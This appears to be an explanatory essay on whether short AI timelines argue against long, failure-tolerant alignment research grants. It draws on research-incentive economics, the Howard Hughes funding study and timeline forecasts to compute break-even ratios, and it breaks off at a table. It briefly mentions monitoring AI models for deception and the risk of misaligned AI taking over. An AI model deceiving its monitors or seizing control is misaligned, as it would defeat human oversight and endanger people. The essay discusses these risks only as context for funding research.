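# Do short AI timelines weaken the case for patient, failure-tolerant alignment funding?

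## The argument and its premises

AI alignment research is the study of how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Philanthropic foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, and they must choose between projects that give results within a year or two and projects that may need most of a decade. Because AI that transforms the world could arrive before the slower projects finish, some argue for moving money out of slow research. There is also a serious case against doing so.

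### Alignment research and two example grants

Developers train an AI system by rewarding it for doing well on something they can measure, and that measure can differ from what they intended. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out that systems can get better at achieving the goals people give them without getting better at doing what people actually want.

Testing catches some of these failures but not all of them, because nobody can test every situation and researchers do not fully understand how trained systems generalise, meaning how they behave in situations outside their training. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses how two neural networks (the kind of program behind modern AI) can do equally well in training but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently when the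 situation changes. The paper concludes that standard tests are not enough to show that a widely used, generally intelligent system is safe. The Alignment Project, a grant scheme of the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from a similar worry, that current methods for training and controlling AI will probably not be enough for future systems.

Two invented grants will serve as examples throughout.

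The testing project lasts 18 months. Its team measures how often an existing safety technique, such as using a second AI model to monitor the first for signs of deception, works on current models. At the end, the funder has a success rate, and a developer who finds it high enough can start using the technique soon afterwards.

The theory programme is an eight-year alignment agenda, which is a connected programme of research towards aligned AI. Its team tries to build a theory of how trained systems generalise that would let a developer predict, from the training data and method, how a system will behave in untested situations. After 18 months the team might have some definitions, a few theorems about toy systems and a list of ideas that failed. If both grants cost the same per year, the money for the theory programme would fund five testing projects, with six months' funding left over.

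Some researchers are doing the slower kind of work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer one piece of a theory. They break a developer's intention into many specific requirements and establish how much independent testing would give rigorous evidence that a system meets them. They leave open when success carries over to requirements the system has never encountered. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK institute and the research group Timaeus, is making a larger attempt. Its founders want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in settings people control will carry over to settings they do not, and they describe their plan as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail".

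### Timelines and patience

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the newsletter of the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests some markers: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because plans that produce results after it are likely to be seriously disrupted.

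An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. People with "short timelines" put much of the probability on the next few years. Most forecasters spread their probability widely, with some on the next year or two and some on dates decades away, so a single year summarizes their views poorly.

A funder's review horizon is how long it waits before judging a project and deciding whether to renew it. Failure tolerance is a commitment not to punish researchers for disappointing early results. Patient funding combines a long review horizon with failure tolerance. Under a short review cycle, the funder agrees on deliverables at the start, checks for them soon after, and may end the grant if they are missing. American biomedicine has both systems, and Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, found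 that scientists with patient funding produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished colleagues on short cycles.

A long grant is not necessarily a patient one. A funder could approve the theory programme for eight years but threaten to end it every 18 months. The team would have good reason to spend the first 18 months on a theorem it already knew how to prove.

### The argument against patient funding

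The argument has five premises.

1. Long horizons and tolerance of failure produce more breakthroughs.
2. Those breakthroughs come late.
3. Alignment research that matures after transformative AI arrives is worth little.
4. Transformative AI will probably arrive first.
5. The quick projects that the money could buy instead are worth more.

So funders should cut patient alignment funding.

Premise 1 favours patient funding, and the argument includes it because the theory programme would otherwise have no special claim to funding. Premise 2 concerns gestation time, the time from funding a piece of research to its results being in use. For the theory programme this is longer than eight years, because after the last theorem developers still have to turn the theory into a way of training models. Resolution's founders observe that no existing nonprofit in alignment theory has yet changed how developers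 train the largest systems, and they call the challenges of doing so within two or three years "immense". Both premises are claims about research funding in general, and the next section, "What patient funding buys, and how long it takes", sets out the evidence on them.

Premise 3 is a claim about residual value, the share of a project's value that survives if transformative AI arrives before the project is finished. This matters a great deal for the theory programme but hardly at all for the testing project, which will probably finish in time. If transformative AI arrives in year five, the theory team will have half a theory, which may be useless or may be what somebody, possibly an AI system, needs to complete the work quickly. A handoff is the passing of an unfinished line of research to AI systems that continue it, under human direction or alone. Premise 3 depends largely on the prospects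 for such handoffs. "Whether AI systems can finish what people start" examines those prospects.

Premise 4 concerns the in-time probability, the chance that a project's results are in use before transformative AI arrives. This chance depends on the project as much as on the timeline. Someone who thinks transformative AI is most likely to come in five years should reject premise 4 for the testing project and accept it for the theory programme. "The chance that results come too late" compares current forecasts with realistic gestation times.

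Premises 1 to 4 fit together in a short formula. Let V be the value of the finished theory if it comes in time, p the in-time probability and r the residual value. The programme is then worth

V × [p + (1 − p) × r]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that V is 10, p is 0.3 and r is 0.1. The theory programme is then worth 3.7, compared with 10 if time were unlimited. If the five testing projects are worth 5 together, the funder should choose them. But if r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the timeline stays the same, the theory programme is worth 6.5 and the funder should choose it instead.

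The conclusion therefore depends most on premise 5. Even if premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true, the theory programme can still deserve its funding, provided V is large enough or the quick projects are poor enough. Some researchers have already judged quick work the better choice. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, describes its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where experiments give prompt feedback, and calls on others to follow.

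One consideration behind premise 5 is leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be correct. Leverage is separate from probability, so a funder might think transformative AI is unlikely to arrive by the end of 2027 and still direct money at that case because few others would be prepared for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes how far that reasoning goes. The section "Whether effort counts for more if AI comes soon" covers this dispute.

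### The case for long, neglected agendas

Defenders of patient funding can accept premises 1 and 2, and premise 4 for many projects. They argue that because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, a funder has to plan for late arrival as well as early, and slow projects do best when arrival is late. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect on the world. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. Someone with shorter timelines would guess a lower share.

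Waiting to find out whether timelines are long would delay the research. If the funder waits until 2030, an eight-year programme ends in 2038. Forethought makes the general point that some work for long timelines loses value when people defer it.

Nobody knows which approach will work. In explaining a grant of about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, OpenAI says that "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated" outside work becomes especially important if key current methods do not scale as expected. Five projects that test current models are correlated because they all rely on future models being similar enough for the results to carry over. If future models are too different, all five fail. The theory programme may well fail too, but probably for some other reason, so a funder who funds both kinds of work is less exposed to a single mistake.

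Another consideration is neglectedness, meaning how little money and labour a problem or agenda receives relative to its importance. The first team to work seriously on a question usually has more to find than the fiftieth. Braun (2026) complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives in AI safety are biased against ambitious research. If so, slow agendas may be short of money for reasons unrelated to their merit. Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), even though less ambitious approaches give more immediate value.

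An agenda can also be neglected because informed people considered it and rejected it. A commenter who posts as Buck told Braun that interpretability research had probably been bad for the field, because the people doing it could have done more useful work instead. Buck was glad that the theory group ARC had pursued its own ambitious work, so the objection was to interpretability in particular rather than to ambitious research in general. The section "Whether neglected long-term agendas deserve extra weight" discusses how a funder might distinguish rejected agendas from overlooked ones.

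The last part of the case disputes premise 3. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can direct future AIs doing research to a problem worth their time, and that without one people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment. On this view, the theory programme is worth starting even if nobody expects its human team to finish.

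### Three conclusions that "cut" can cover

The word "cut" could mean that patient funding is worth less than before, that it should get a smaller share of the money, or that it should get nothing. These claims need different amounts of justification.

Shorter timelines make patient funding less valuable. The theory programme becomes less likely to finish in time, which lowers its expected value unless a partial theory is as useful as a complete one. Ord accepts this much, as does Charbel-Raphaël, a critic who replied to Vladimir_Nesov that short timelines probably reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. Charbel-Raphaël offered that figure as a judgment and gave no calculation.

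Short timelines justify a smaller share of funding for patient projects only if they reduce the value of those projects more than the value of the alternatives. That is plausible for the theory programme and the testing project, but it is a separate claim. If Braun is right about incentives, the ideal share for patient work could fall and still be higher than the share it gets today.

Patient projects can receive a smaller share of funding and still get more money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the philanthropic funder committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. If the share going to patient projects had halved between those years, they would still have received over 40 per cent more money.

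Giving patient projects nothing is much harder to justify, because the best of them would have to be worth less than the weakest quick project in the budget. A funder with a large budget pays for the best quick projects first, so the weakest may not be worth much. Even after the tenfold discount, a theory once worth fifty times as much as that weakest testing project would still be worth five times as much.

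Coefficient Giving takes short timelines seriously without concluding that they weaken the case for patient funding. It has a team planning for transformative AI within the next few years, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Yet it still lists "neglected, time-intensive priorities" among the things it must balance, and it has given $160 million to Resolution, its largest AI safety grant. A funder can decide quickly and then wait a long time for results. Resolution is only partly an example of this patience, because its founders are investing heavily in automation to speed up the research.

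A kill criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the funder stops a project. A protected bet is a long-term project whose money the funder commits in advance and cannot withdraw at ordinary reviews. A funder who wants to keep some slow work can consider using both. The theory programme, for example, could have eight years of guaranteed money and an agreement at the outset about what would end it early. The section "Whether a funder can tolerate failure and still stop projects" covers whether that agreement would undermine the guarantee, and "How to divide the money" covers the size of the shares.

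## What patient funding buys, and how long it takes

The case for patient funding rests on a study of American biologists and on a theory of incentives that explains why people avoid risky work when a funder punishes early failure.

### When exploring pays

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The researcher can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one whose chance is unknown. The new method looks less likely to succeed at first, but one success would make it look better than the familiar one. Manso calls using the familiar method in both periods exploitation. Exploration means starting with the new method, then keeping it after a success or switching to the familiar one after a failure.

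Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method either always works or never works, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it works. The expected number of successes is then:

| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Exploration | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The 0.7 comes from a 40 per cent chance of having a method that never fails and a 60 per cent chance of going back to the known one, which works half the time (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5). Compared with staying on the known method, exploring lowers the chance of success by 0.1 at first and raises it by 0.2 later.

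Now suppose the second period may never come. Let s be the chance that it does, p the known method's chance of success, e the new method's chance at first sight, and q its chance once it has succeeded. Exploring pays if

s × e × (q − p) ≥ p − e

The left side is the expected later gain and the right side is the immediate loss. Setting s to 1 gives Manso's original condition. In the example, the gain is 0.2 × s and the loss is 0.1, so exploring is worthwhile only if the second period is at least 50 per cent likely. An alignment funder might not get a second period, because transformative AI could arrive first.

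Manso points out that more periods make exploring more attractive, because the researcher can use what they learned for longer. With the values used in the paper's graphs (p = 0.5, e = 0.3, q = 0.7), exploring produces fewer expected successes over two periods than not exploring. The researcher expects 0.2 fewer successes in the first period and only 0.06 more in each later one, so it takes four later periods to come out ahead.

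Sharing has a similar effect because, as Manso notes, a whole team benefits when one member discovers a better method. If ten researchers could use the new method in the second period of the invented example, the later gain would be 2 × s instead of 0.2 × s. One of them should then explore even if the second period is only 5 per cent likely. Alignment research could benefit in this way, since many developers could use a good theory of generalisation. But the 5 per cent figure does not apply directly to the theory programme, because the example assumes that one period is enough to learn whether the method works and that everybody can adopt it at once. If the programme needs eight years to learn whether its theory works, s is the chance that there is still time to use the answer after year eight.

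### Why early failure has to go unpunished

So far the researcher and the funder have wanted the same thing. Manso then supposes that the funder can see results but not which method produced them, and that the researcher finds work burdensome and could choose to do none.

If the funder renews the grant only after a success in the first period, then with the same invented numbers, a researcher has a 50 per cent chance of renewal with the known method and a 40 per cent chance with the new one. A researcher who mainly wants the renewal will choose the known method, even though exploring would produce more.

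Suppose instead that the funder guarantees funding for the second period and pays a bonus only for success in it. The known method gives a 50 per cent chance of the bonus, and exploring gives 70 per cent. If the bonus is large enough to make up for the trouble of trying something new, the researcher explores.

In Manso's general solution, the cheapest scheme that gets a researcher to explore also pays for success in the second period but not in the first, because paying for early success would reward the known method. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

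The scheme can even include a bonus for failing early. In the example Manso uses for his graphs, someone exploring a new method fails in the first period 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for someone using the known method. The explorer succeeds twice in a row only 21 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent. An early failure is therefore better evidence of exploration than two successes are, and rewarding early failure can be the cheaper way to encourage exploration if the new method takes enough extra effort.

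Researchers also have to trust the funder. Pierre Azoulay, an economist who co-wrote the study of biologists, told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". Manso proves that no series of short contracts can match the long contract for exploration, and that in some cases short contracts cannot induce exploration at all. If the funder pays for early success, the researcher uses the known method, and if it pays for early failure, the researcher does nothing.

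Short timelines make this harder for a funder. If a researcher thinks the second period has only a 50% chance of happening, a bonus in that period is worth half as much to them, so the funder would have to promise twice as much for the same effect. Researchers who care about the outcome for its own sake may need less of an incentive.

Manso's results support giving researchers prompt feedback rather than leaving them alone, because an explorer has to know that the first attempt failed in order to change course. The threat of ending the work discourages idleness, but it also discourages exploration. A funder who can partly observe what researchers are doing, as an alignment funder can by reading a team's drafts and code, should also reward that directly and rely less on results.

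The model has some experimental support. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, in which they could adjust a strategy they had inherited or look for a better one. Some received a fixed wage and some a share of all profits. Others received a share of the profits from the last ten rounds only, so early losses did not reduce their pay. This last group explored more and was more likely to find a better strategy. Ederer and Manso also found evidence that the threat of termination can undermine innovation and that a payment on dismissal can reduce the damage. Running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from running a research programme, but everyone in the main comparison had the same 20 rounds, so the difference in results came from how people were paid rather than from extra time.

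### The Howard Hughes study

The best-known evidence from real science is a 2011 study by Azoulay and colleagues. It compared patient funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder. The institute chose scientists and let them decide what to work on. Its appointments lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment got two more years of reduced funding. The standard NIH grant paid for a specific project for about three years, and the money stopped if the scientist failed to win a renewal.

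Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their publications until 2006. To estimate how these scientists would have done without the appointment, they compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and with 92 holders of MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to some established grantees to extend their funding without a new competition.

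The scientists who received Hughes appointments might have been better from the start. To account for this, the economists first estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed, given their record, and gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled the appointees (propensity-score weighting). They then compared changes over time instead of levels (difference-in-differences). If appointees went from two major papers a year to five while the comparison group went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers a year, which is the appointees' gain of three minus the comparison group's gain of one.

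The appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited one per cent of papers by 96 per cent. It also raised the number of flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least cited earlier work, after adjusting for age, by 35 per cent. The subject keywords on appointees' papers were newer and differed more from those on their own previous work, which suggests that they were exploring.

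Azoulay and colleagues treat the extra flops as a sign of riskier research, but the numbers only partly support this. Flops rose by about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became major hits rose by about 40 per cent. Some of the extra flops may have come from publishing more. But if the institute had merely picked people who were about to improve, they would probably have flopped less often. Their change of topics is also hard to explain that way.

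Selection could still bias the comparison. The method accounts for lasting differences between the groups and any differences visible in their records, but not for something that only the selection panel noticed, such as a promising unpublished result. Prestige may also have helped the Hughes investigators, since other scientists might read and cite their work more readily.

Appointees also had larger budgets, so some of the extra papers could have come from better equipment or more staff rather than from longer appointments.

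The result may not carry over to alignment. The appointees were accomplished biologists with established laboratories, in a field that largely agreed on what makes a good experiment. Much alignment research comes from new teams, and alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter. Alignment funders also want methods that work and that developers can use, and a highly cited paper is a poor proxy for that.

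### How soon the gain appears

A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years needs to know when the extra breakthroughs came. The main estimates do not show this, because they average over everything the scientists published between appointment and 2006, a period of 11 to 13 years.

The same average can result from gains that arrive at very different times. Suppose a scientist would normally publish one major paper a year. If the appointment immediately doubles that rate, the scientist publishes 24 major papers in 12 years. If it has no effect for six years and then triples the rate, the total is also 24. After five years, though, the scientist has published five extra papers in the first case and none in the second. The first case would make patient funding attractive even to someone with short timelines.

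Manso's model gives a reason to expect some delay, since exploring new ideas tends to worsen results before it improves them. The length of the delay depends on how quickly a researcher can tell that an idea has failed. Freedom to change direction may even save time, because a Hughes investigator could drop a failing project without waiting for the next grant.

The time to publication is also only part of gestation time. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) contrasts two cases from medicine. In the first, scientists worked out basic gene splicing in 1973, and by the late 1970s competing teams were racing to use it to make human insulin. The scientific risk looked fairly low, and the difficulty was in execution. US regulators approved the product in 1982, nine years after the technique appeared.

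The other case is cancer immunotherapy, which uses the immune system to attack tumours. The scientific risk was much larger, because it seemed very hard to target cancer cells and spare healthy tissue. In 1996 James Allison's laboratory showed that blocking a natural brake on immune cells could make mice reject tumours. The first drug to use the idea won approval 15 years later, in 2011.

The theory programme is more like immunotherapy, since nobody knows whether a usable theory of generalisation exists, so Premise 2 is plausible for research of this kind. But the medical dates are a poor guide to how long alignment research would take, because much of the delay in medicine comes from clinical trials, and an AI developer can adopt a new training method without one.

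### Newer evidence on grants and risk

Azoulay and Greenblatt examined whether ordinary grant review discourages risk. They took 103,164 cycles of standard NIH grants between 1980 and 2015 and recorded whether each grant won a renewal. Scientists do not agree on how to measure risk, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures, all based on the papers from the grant's first cycle. They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, controlling for investigator, institution and grant characteristics.

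| Sign of risk-taking | Gap in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results, either hits or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupts existing knowledge | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A move away from the investigator's earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Risky grants did worse on every measure. Novel work overall did better than average, so reviewers were apparently not hostile to new topics. But the penalty for risk was larger when the work was novel or the investigator was inexperienced, and both conditions are common in alignment research.

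Some penalty for risk is reasonable because a funder should not renew every failure, but Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect this one is too large. Among the grants that were renewed, the riskier ones later produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests reviewers were turning down some useful work. The data are observational, so something other than risk may have caused the lower renewal rates. They also cover only proposals that had already won funding once, and Azoulay and Greenblatt expect the penalty to be larger among all applicants.

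This supports part of premise 1. If reviewers punish risk at renewal, scientists have a reason to avoid it, as in Manso's model. But longer grants might not solve the problem, since reviewers could punish the same failures after eight years instead of three.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham tested grant length more directly. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of American academic researchers, offered each a hypothetical grant with randomly varied features, and asked how it would change their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among researchers with tenure, a permanent university post. They conclude that job security and long grants work best together. Even where grant design made a difference, the effect was small.

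Perhaps a professor without tenure cannot use a long grant to take risks, because the tenure decision will come first. The theory programme's staff might be freer to take them if the grant pays their salaries for eight years, since that gives them job security as well as time. But if they expect to apply for other jobs after three years, they will want publications by then, whatever the funder has promised.

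Myers and Tham also found that researchers would give up very little money for a longer grant. Nature reported that professors valued a 1 per cent increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1 per cent increase in duration. At that rate, a professor who gave up a tenth of the money in a five-year grant would want almost two extra years. The professors expected to find other funding, so they did not seem to regard the length of any single grant as an important constraint. An alignment team with only two or three possible funders might value a longer grant more.

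Longer and larger grants also made researchers slightly less concerned with speed. Myers and Tham infer that some of the racing in science is competition for resources. A slower pace might be healthy in most sciences, but for an alignment funder with short timelines it is another small drawback of patient funding.

The survey questions were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with a real grant. Michael Lauer, then the NIH official responsible for outside research, took a more favourable view of time. His *In Research, Time is as Important as Money* reports that the agency's data suggest a grant's duration predicts its outcome at least as well as its size does. This is compatible with the survey, because researchers may undervalue time, or reviewers may give longer grants to stronger proposals.

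According to the same article, 80 per cent of the 5,467 standard NIH grants awarded in 2015 ran for four or five years. The difference in length between NIH grants and Hughes appointments had therefore largely disappeared since the Hughes investigators took up their posts. If length were the main advantage of a Hughes appointment, most NIH grantees would now have it too.

### Which ingredient does the work

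A Hughes appointment combined a long horizon with tolerance of early failure, freedom to choose topics and a larger budget. Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists who had the whole package with scientists who did not, so their results cannot show how much each part contributed. Even the MERIT comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because MERIT scientists' long funding extended an existing project and they lacked the freedom of a Hughes appointment.

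Other evidence suggests what failure tolerance, freedom and length each contribute. In the lemonade-stand experiment, protecting people from early losses and rewarding later success increased exploration without any extra time. Freedom seems to matter too. In a survey cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt, 78 per cent of scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme, said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. Many said they would take on more ambitious programmes or move to new topics. The evidence for length alone is weaker. In the Myers and Tham survey, longer funding encouraged risk only among people with secure jobs, and only slightly.

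A funder can also take more risk when choosing projects. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found in *Choose Your Moments* that scientists asked to allocate research money prefer projects on which reviewers disagree. This preference is strongest among those with the most expertise in a proposal's subject, and it weakens but does not disappear when budgets are tight. Ranking proposals by average score ignores the preference, and Carson and colleagues estimate that taking it into account would change about a tenth of marginal funding decisions. An alignment funder could give weight to reviewer disagreement as easily for 18-month grants as for eight-year ones.

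These distinctions weaken the argument against patient funding, because short timelines are mainly a reason to avoid the long horizon. A short timeline doesn't justify punishing a team for a failed experiment or telling it what to study. A funder who cuts all patient funding because time is short may lose the parts that encourage breakthroughs along with the part that has the least evidence behind it.

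A funder can separate them only up to a point. Tolerating a failure is useful only if the researcher has time to try again, and the time needed depends on the work. The testing team may find out within weeks that a monitoring technique does not work on current models. An 18-month grant leaves room for several such failures if the funder waits until the end to judge the results. The theory team could spend three years on a set of definitions before discovering that they are not useful, and would then need several more years to try again. For that kind of research, a funder cannot offer much tolerance without also offering a long horizon.

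## The chance that results come too late

Premise 4 is that transformative AI will probably arrive before slow research is in use, and premise 3 is that late results are worth little. By putting numbers on both premises, a funder can calculate how much more valuable a slow project must be than a quick one to deserve the same money.

### The break-even ratio

A project's expected value depends on its value if it finishes in time (V), its residual value (r) and the probability that it finishes in time (q, unrelated to the q in Manso's model). V already allows for ordinary scientific failure, so a programme with a one-in-ten chance of producing a theory worth 100 has a V of 10.

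In these symbols, the expected value is

V × [q + r × (1 − q)]

Under premise 4, q is below one half for slow projects, and under premise 3, r is close to zero. The term in square brackets is the share of V that the funder can expect to keep, and it never falls below r, however short the timeline. Bad timing can therefore reduce a project's value by at most 90% if r is 0.1, and by at most 50% if r is 0.5.

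Now take a slow project and a quick one that cost the same. They are equally good investments when

V(slow) ÷ V(quick) = [q + r(1 − q)] for the quick project ÷ [q + r(1 − q)] for the slow project

This is the break-even ratio. If late results are worth nothing, it equals the probability that the quick project's results arrive in time divided by the same probability for the slow project. For the two example grants, the five testing projects together count as the quick project.

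### A worked example

Ord's essay for Forethought quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people with short timelines. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Ord treats that as transformative AI. Ord splits the forecast by US presidential term:

| Period | Chance that the AI arrives then |
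|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A project due by January 2029 is in time unless the AI arrives this term, so its q is 1 − 0.28, or 0.72. A project due by January 2033 is in time unless the AI arrives this term or next, so its q is 1 − 0.28 − 0.35, or 0.37. With r at zero, the slow project must be 0.72 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.95, times as valuable as the quick one.

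Suppose the slow project keeps a tenth of its value if its results come too late. The funder can then expect 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.63, or 0.433, of the project's full value, and the break-even ratio falls to 1.66.

The theory programme is slower than that. If it starts in January 2027 and runs eight years, and developers then need two years to build the theory into their training, its results would be in use in January 2037. The testing projects would finish in mid-2028 and could be in use by January 2029. The next table compares projects with different due dates against the testing projects, whose residual value is set at zero.

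| Slow project in use by | q | Break-even, r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2033 | 0.37 | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.05 |
| January 2037 | 0.24 | 3.00 | 2.28 | 1.16 |

On this forecast, the theory programme has to be worth three times as much as the five testing projects together if a half-finished theory is useless, but only slightly more than them if it has half the value of a finished one. The size of r depends on handoffs to AI systems, which a later section discusses.

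A threefold advantage is a lot to require, but it is possible. Ord remarks that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. If late results are worthless, Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold discount requires a q of 0.1. Kokotajlo gave about a 10 per cent chance that arrival is more than 25 years away, so on his forecast the tenfold discount fits research that takes 25 years. By comparison, the theory programme's discount is about fourfold, and the testing projects also have a small discount.

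The programme's finishing date is also uncertain, so the funder can average q over the possible dates. If the theory is equally likely to be in use in January 2033 and in January 2037, q is the average of 0.37 and 0.24, or about 0.31. This assumes that the speed of the research and the AI's arrival date are independent. They may not be, since AI that arrives early would probably also have sped up the research.

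The same calculation applies to Ord's five-year book, which keeps 80 per cent of its value when q is 0.8 and r is zero. Ord nearly did not write an earlier book, *The Precipice*, for fear that the technology was too close, but there turned out to be time. The 80 per cent depends on Ord's timeline, though. Kokotajlo's median in the same essay was 2030, and on that timeline a book due in 2031 would keep less than half its value.

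### Very short timelines hurt quick projects too

The break-even ratio shows that shorter timelines to transformative AI do not always strengthen a funder's case for favouring quick work.

When r is zero, the break-even ratio depends only on what happens between the two due dates. In the first example, a world that reaches January 2029 without transformative AI has a 0.37 ÷ 0.72, or about 51 per cent, chance of reaching January 2033 without it. The break-even ratio is 1 divided by that chance, or about 1.95. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of arrival by January 2029 from 28 to 50 per cent but leaves the 51 per cent unchanged. The quick project's q falls to 0.5 and the slow project's to about 0.26. Both lose the same proportion of their value, so the ratio stays at 1.95. If the slow project has a residual value of 0.1, the ratio falls from 1.66 to 1.51, because the slow project keeps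 some value even if its results come too late.

The revised forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) shows the same thing. During 2025, Greenblatt's probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 fell from 25 to 15 per cent, and the probability for the start of 2033 fell from 50 to 45. These longer timelines helped the quick project more than the slow one. The quick project's q rose from 0.75 to 0.85 and the slow one's only from 0.50 to 0.55, so the break-even ratio rose slightly, from 1.50 to 1.55.

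Slow research loses the most when advanced AI is likely to arrive after the quick projects finish but before the slow ones do. A funder who hears that "timelines have shortened" should ask which arrival years have become more likely.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things.

Kokotajlo's recent timelines are shorter than the one Ord quoted. According to a commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, his median for top-expert-level AI was November 2028 by August 2026, with a 23 per cent chance by the end of 2027. In late November the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who is well known for arguing for longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagreed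 mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil puts it at around 20. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Some of the recent shortening of timelines followed a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people reconsidering their timelines in response.

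The finding matters for q because research that speeds itself up could shorten the time left. A gap that would have taken four years to close at the old pace takes two at the new one. But METR measured the rate of improvement at one company, on tasks with clear criteria for success. Using that rate to estimate when transformative AI will arrive also requires guessing how much of the remaining work has such criteria.

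Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave the starkest warning. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a podcast the same month, according to Mowshowitz, Christiano described a potential takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. A "high risk" is not a median, so it does not give a value for q. But if a takeover came within six to twelve months, the 18-month testing project would also finish too late. Both values of q would then be near zero, so the choice between the two grants would depend on which left more behind when unfinished, and work on a pause might be more useful than either.

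Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the other end. It reports an April and May survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Respondents forecast when a commercially available system would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' central date was 2047.

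Those dates are conditional, so a funder has to multiply their probabilities by the 80 per cent. That gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

On average, the same panel of experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will have had an impact at least comparable to agriculture's. That is higher than their implied chance of the demanding system described above, so they seem to think AI could transform the world before it can match strong professionals in every occupation. The 35 per cent figure may be more relevant to a funder asking when plans will be disrupted.

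Ord's forecast falls between these extremes, with a median of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over if misaligned. Ord's 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog reported in September that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median of February 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the site defines it. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

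The table applies the formula to the forecasts with enough information about both due dates. Some entries are bounds because the forecaster gave a median or quartile near the due date rather than a figure for the date itself.

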